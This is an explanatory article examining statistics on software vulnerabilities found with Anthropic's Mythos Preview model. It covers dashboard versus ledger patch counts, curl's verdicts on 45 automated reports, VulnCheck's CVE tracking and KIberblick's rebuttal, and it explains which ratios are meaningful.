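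A model that is better at exploiting flaws can raise the count of verified vulnerabilities even if it finds no more of them. An engineer at a partner might have received 1,000 plausible descriptions from an older model and had time to test 200. If Mythos Preview wrote working demonstrations for 600 of the same 1,000, the engineer could confirm those much more quickly, and the verified total could triple.

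## How many of the reported flaws were accepted, fixed or exploited

By November 2, 2026, maintainers had patched 629 (12 percent) of the 5,087 open-source findings Anthropic had reported to them. A week later, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knew of real attacks using two of them. Nobody has published how many of the partners' 129,000 vulnerabilities have been fixed, assigned CVEs or used in attacks.

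The number of findings that maintainers accepted is harder to determine. Anthropic counts 3,635 as "acknowledged by maintainer", but that only means the maintainer responded to the report, possibly to reject it. Acceptance is visible only in projects that publish their verdicts, as curl does.

### Two counts of patches

Anthropic's website has two different counts of repaired flaws. The count in the dashboard's summary was 97 in May and 629 in November, while the count in the disclosure ledger was 202 in September and 217 in November. Different sources quote different counts, so their figures together look like one series with a sudden jump in November.

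| Date of the count | Dashboard: "patched upstream" | Ledger: marked "fixed" |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 97 | 27 |
| August 26 | 421 | 202 |
| November 2 | 629 | 217 |

The dashboard counts a finding as patched once a patch has come out after Anthropic's report, even if the maintainer never replied. The ledger's "fixed" label seems to be applied later. A finding's project is named in the ledger only when the disclosure window closes, and Garrity could sort all 202 "fixed" findings into 113 projects, so the label probably appears only after the window closes. Suppose the maintainer of the image library releases the missing length check on October 20. The dashboard can count the patch on November 2, while the ledger still shows a hash marked "disclosed", because Anthropic is giving users time to install the update. This explanation is an inference, because Anthropic's glossary defines "patched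 upstream" but not "fixed".

In September, Garrity took the gap as a sign that AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough. Some of the mismatches do look like mistakes. For example, Anthropic's separate list of CVEs had 70 entries while the main ledger had 82, and a waiting period doesn't explain why two public lists of the same identifiers would differ.

The choice of count matters most for the trend. Between late August and early November, the ledger gained only 15 fixes, and Garrity concluded that fixes had stalled. The dashboard gained 208 over the same period, or about three a day, compared with 3.4 a day between late May and late August. Maintainers kept patching at nearly the same pace while the number of reports grew much faster. At three a day, they would need about four years to patch the other 4,458, although they will never patch some that they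 don't consider worth fixing.

The two counts should move closer together next year, when Anthropic's shorter disclosure windows take effect.

### Why most reports had no patch

On June 8, Bruce Schneier complained on Schneier on Security that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched, and called this "weird". At the time, the dashboard listed patches for 6 percent of the reported findings. The low share is less strange given that most maintainers still had plenty of time before Anthropic's 90-day deadline. On June 9, Garrity found that only ten undisclosed findings had passed the deadline and another 168 were getting close.

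Schneier's other complaint, about withheld details, is stronger for the partners' findings than for the open-source ones, which outsiders could at least track through hashes and totals. The missing data also weakens Schneier's unqualified claim that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader replied to the post that nobody could know this without the data.

Part of Anthropic's explanation, which SecurityWeek quoted in May, was that it had probably missed some patches. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the fix by scanning the code with Claude. On May 22, it knew of nine such patches among the 97. It also admitted that its reports were adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem", which it called "a genuine problem". Some maintainers asked it to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos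 Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

Curl's lead developer, who receives such reports, describes the same overload. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that AI reports used to be full of invented functions and crashes that never happened, but that these have practically disappeared since the spring. Curl now gets accurate reports in large numbers, and AI had a part in all of the hundreds of reports that arrived in recent months. Accurate reports take more work, because a maintainer can dismiss obvious nonsense in minutes but has to investigate a plausible claim. In the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that assessing one issue takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick.

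Many of the reports were also fairly new in November. In late August, the ledger listed about 2,300 findings as reported, including the fixed ones, so more than half of November's 5,087 may have reached maintainers in the previous ten weeks. The share could be smaller, because Anthropic updates the ledger in batches and some of the new entries may describe older reports.

### Curl's verdict on 45 reports

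The curl figures VulnCheck published on November 9 (19 of 34 reports rejected, six accepted and nine undecided) were an interim count. Curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, in late October. On November 5, it received an automated email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities, of which Claude rated one medium and the others low. The email also came with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the verdicts on all 45 vulnerabilities on November 18, when curl's developers had not yet analyzed the 23 bugs.

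| Curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The accepted reports include the one that Claude had rated medium, which curl's developers lowered to low. The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The number accepted fell from six to five after the interim count, so the developers apparently changed their minds about at least one.

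Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* how curl reaches these verdicts. Since late October, the project has handled suspected low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Each report starts with a label that invites anyone to comment, and the developers then rate it none, low or medium. A bug that carries some risk can still be rated "none" if the developers consider the risk too small for "low". Anyone with a good argument can ask them to reconsider.

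The missing length check in the image library is always a bug, and the programmer would fix the same line of code in every case, but it is a vulnerability only if an attacker can gain something from it. If the overlong title can come only from a command that users type on their own computers, they can crash only their own program, and an intruder able to type that command could do far worse without the bug. In a less clear case, an attack might work only on a rare type of computer with unusual settings, and a maintainer could reasonably call that a low-severity vulnerability or just a bug.

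Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability can also depend on the documentation. In May, a Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and a fourth was just a bug. Suppose the image library's manual says that apps must check a title's length before passing it to a certain function. An app that skips the check has a vulnerability, but the library works as documented.

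The findings called "confirmed" in the May report had been confirmed only by the model that made them, after it inspected the source code again. No one on curl's team had yet agreed with them.

Curl judged that 41 of its 45 reports, or 91 percent, identified real problems, but that only 11 percent were vulnerabilities by its standard. Claude's accuracy on these reports therefore depends on whether a finding has to be a bug or a vulnerability. VulnCheck argues that curl's verdicts cast doubt on Anthropic's true positive rate, which was 94.2 percent in November. But that rate is based on whether outside firms consider a finding "a real bug", so the verdicts cast more doubt on calling the findings vulnerabilities. Anthropic encourages confusion between the two terms, because its dashboard also describes the rate as the share of findings that the firms judged to be "a real vulnerability".

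Other projects might accept a larger share. Curl's developers have recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, and other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the months before the first Mythos scan, so the easier flaws were gone. Claude also hadn't rated any of the 45 as high or critical. Still, 80 percent of these reports turned out to be bugs but not vulnerabilities, compared with about 43 percent of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 under mostly similar conditions.

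Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. By November 18, curl's developers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in two weeks. They may leave the service if its findings remain so trivial.

### 442 CVEs and two known attacks

Garrity began tracking Anthropic's CVEs in April because Anthropic had published no full list. A first search found 75 CVEs that mentioned the company, according to VulnCheck. Only 40 credited its researchers with the discovery, and one named Project Glasswing.

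Garrity now keeps a public list drawn from CVE records, GitHub advisories, Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's ledger. Garrity also reads advisories by hand to catch CVEs that a search would miss. By November 9, the list contained 442 CVEs, or about 0.5 percent of the 93,450 that VulnCheck counted from all finders this year.

VulnCheck compares the 442 with the ledger's 217 fixed findings and concludes that it has tracked more than twice as many vulnerabilities as Anthropic has disclosed. The 230 CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard are a closer match, although Anthropic had publicly named fewer than 100 of them by November 2. Even if all 230 are on Garrity's list, nearly half of the list must come from elsewhere. In April, for example, the list included ten CVEs from Anthropic's work with outside researchers.

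The list doesn't show how many flaws the partners found, because a company that uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product may credit its own engineer, or nobody. Mozilla credited Claude by name in only three CVEs after fixing 271 flaws. The 0.5 percent is therefore the share of published CVEs that can be traced to Anthropic, and the model probably contributed to more of the year's CVEs than that.

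Garrity compared the 442 CVEs with VulnCheck's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited and found two matches. Todd identifies the two known in September as a flaw in Ghost, a system for publishing websites, and one in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a program for sharing files. The Ghost flaw let a stranger read a site's database without logging in. The Rejetto flaw let an attacker forge a login session and pose as a signed-in user. Garrity's list grew from 300 to 442 vulnerabilities between September and November, while the number known to have been exploited stayed at two.

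VulnCheck sees this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings about how dangerous such flaws are. But few vulnerabilities are ever exploited. In its report on the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent, which Todd describes as roughly the rate for vulnerabilities in general. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about six of the 442. The count of two is lower, but the difference could be chance with numbers this small, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

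Anthropic hoped that reporting flaws privately would keep the number of attacks low. A low count in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities could therefore mean that users installed patches before attackers learned of the flaws, or that no attacker would have bothered with them anyway. The count also omits any attack that nobody noticed or reported.

### VulnCheck's criticism and KIberblick's reply

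KIberblick checked VulnCheck's November analysis against the dashboard and found the individual numbers correct, but disagreed with how VulnCheck had interpreted some of them. Its main objection is that VulnCheck used the ledger's 217 fixes although Anthropic knew of 629 patches, which made the repair rate look much worse. The objection is sound, and it applies even more strongly to the trend, because the dashboard recorded 208 new patches in the period for which VulnCheck reported 15.

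Both sides have a commercial or professional interest. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick notes that the analysis ends with an advertisement for VulnCheck's products. KIberblick thinks this probably explains the sharp tone but is no reason to distrust the numbers. KIberblick itself runs a small AI scanning project that has reported 120 findings in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. It attributes that rate to checking every finding before a maintainer sees it. A small project can check every finding, while Anthropic has tens of thousands of candidates waiting.

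KIberblick agrees with VulnCheck that Anthropic has left much of the work to maintainers and that Claude often rates flaws too severely. Anthropic has acknowledged maintainers' complaints about inflated ratings. Garrity suspects that the model rates severity generically, without expert guidance, which fits Anthropic's point that Claude doesn't have each project's own rules.

Some of the coverage added errors. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) subtracts duplicates and withdrawn entries from the ledger and calls the remaining 5,276 validated vulnerabilities, but most of them had gone to maintainers without an outside firm's review. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment before the article appeared.

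### What partners disclosed about repairs

Todd reports that fewer than half of the partners in Anthropic's survey disclosed how many vulnerabilities they had patched. The article does not give the total number patched by those that did.

Some partners may have left the question blank for ordinary reasons. Many companies record repairs by product and release date, and would have to search their records to find which repairs fixed flaws found by Mythos. Others may still have been testing their patches. A company with thousands of unrepaired flaws might also have avoided putting that in writing, because customers or regulators could ask about it. The partners that answered may therefore have a better repair record than the rest.

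Even answers from only some partners would be useful if Anthropic also published how many flaws those partners had found. For example, if 15 partners had found 50,000 vulnerabilities and patched 35,000, their repair rate would be 70 percent. That rate might not hold for the other partners, but it would be the first one measured for any part of the 129,000.

Todd's article begins by stating that few of the partners' findings have been fixed, but it cites Garrity's count of 202 fixes, which covers only Anthropic's open-source scan. Todd later correctly warns that the ledger and the survey cannot be compared directly. The repairs partners have described, such as Mozilla's, suggest a much higher fix rate, though Anthropic chose those examples and they may not be typical.

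### How 129,000 vulnerabilities can exceed a year's CVEs

VulnCheck's unofficial total of 93,450 CVEs works out to about 36,000 in four months at an even pace. The surveyed partners verified about 3.5 times that four-month figure in vulnerabilities between April and July.

That is possible because flaws in private or unreleased software usually get no CVE. Suppose a software maker has verified 1,000 flaws by the end of July. Of these, 600 are in programs that only its own staff use, 200 are in features it has not released, and 120 are unpatched flaws in products on sale. The other 80 are in products that customers have to update. The company groups 50 similar memory errors under five CVEs and gives each of the other 30 its own. It can then accurately report both 1,000 verified vulnerabilities and 35 CVEs.

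If all the surveyed partners resembled this invented company, their 129,000 vulnerabilities would have led to about 4,500 CVEs, less than 5 percent of VulnCheck's total for the year. Most of those CVEs would not credit Anthropic and would be missing from Garrity's list.

Curl's developers agreed that 41 of Anthropic's reports described real problems, but only the five they accepted as vulnerabilities will get CVEs. They send the details to the CVE catalogue only when they release a version with the fix, perhaps several weeks after assigning the CVE number.

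### Why the fixes should not be divided by 129,000

The ledger's 217 fixes are for Anthropic's open-source findings, not the partners', so dividing them by 129,000 to get 0.17 percent doesn't show how much the partners repaired. The result would be the same whether the partners had patched all of their vulnerabilities or none. Some outlets made this mistake in May with 97 patches and 10,000 findings.

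| Calculation | Result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| 629 of 5,087 | 12.4% | Open-source findings reported to maintainers that have a known patch |
| 217 of 5,087 | 4.3% | Reported open-source findings that the ledger marks as fixed |
| 217 of 37,966 | 0.6% | Ledger fixes as a share of all open-source candidates, including those that nobody has reported |
| 217 of 129,000 | 0.2% | Nothing, because the numbers cover different flaws |

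VulnCheck compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates. This fairly shows how far Anthropic's scan is from finished, but it is a poor measure of how maintainers respond, because they cannot patch flaws that nobody has reported to them.

The 12.4 percent figure covers both confirmed and unreviewed findings, and the dashboard doesn't show which of these led to the 629 patches. Maintainers have fixed at most 34 percent of the 1,862 confirmed findings, which would be the share if every patch was for one of them.
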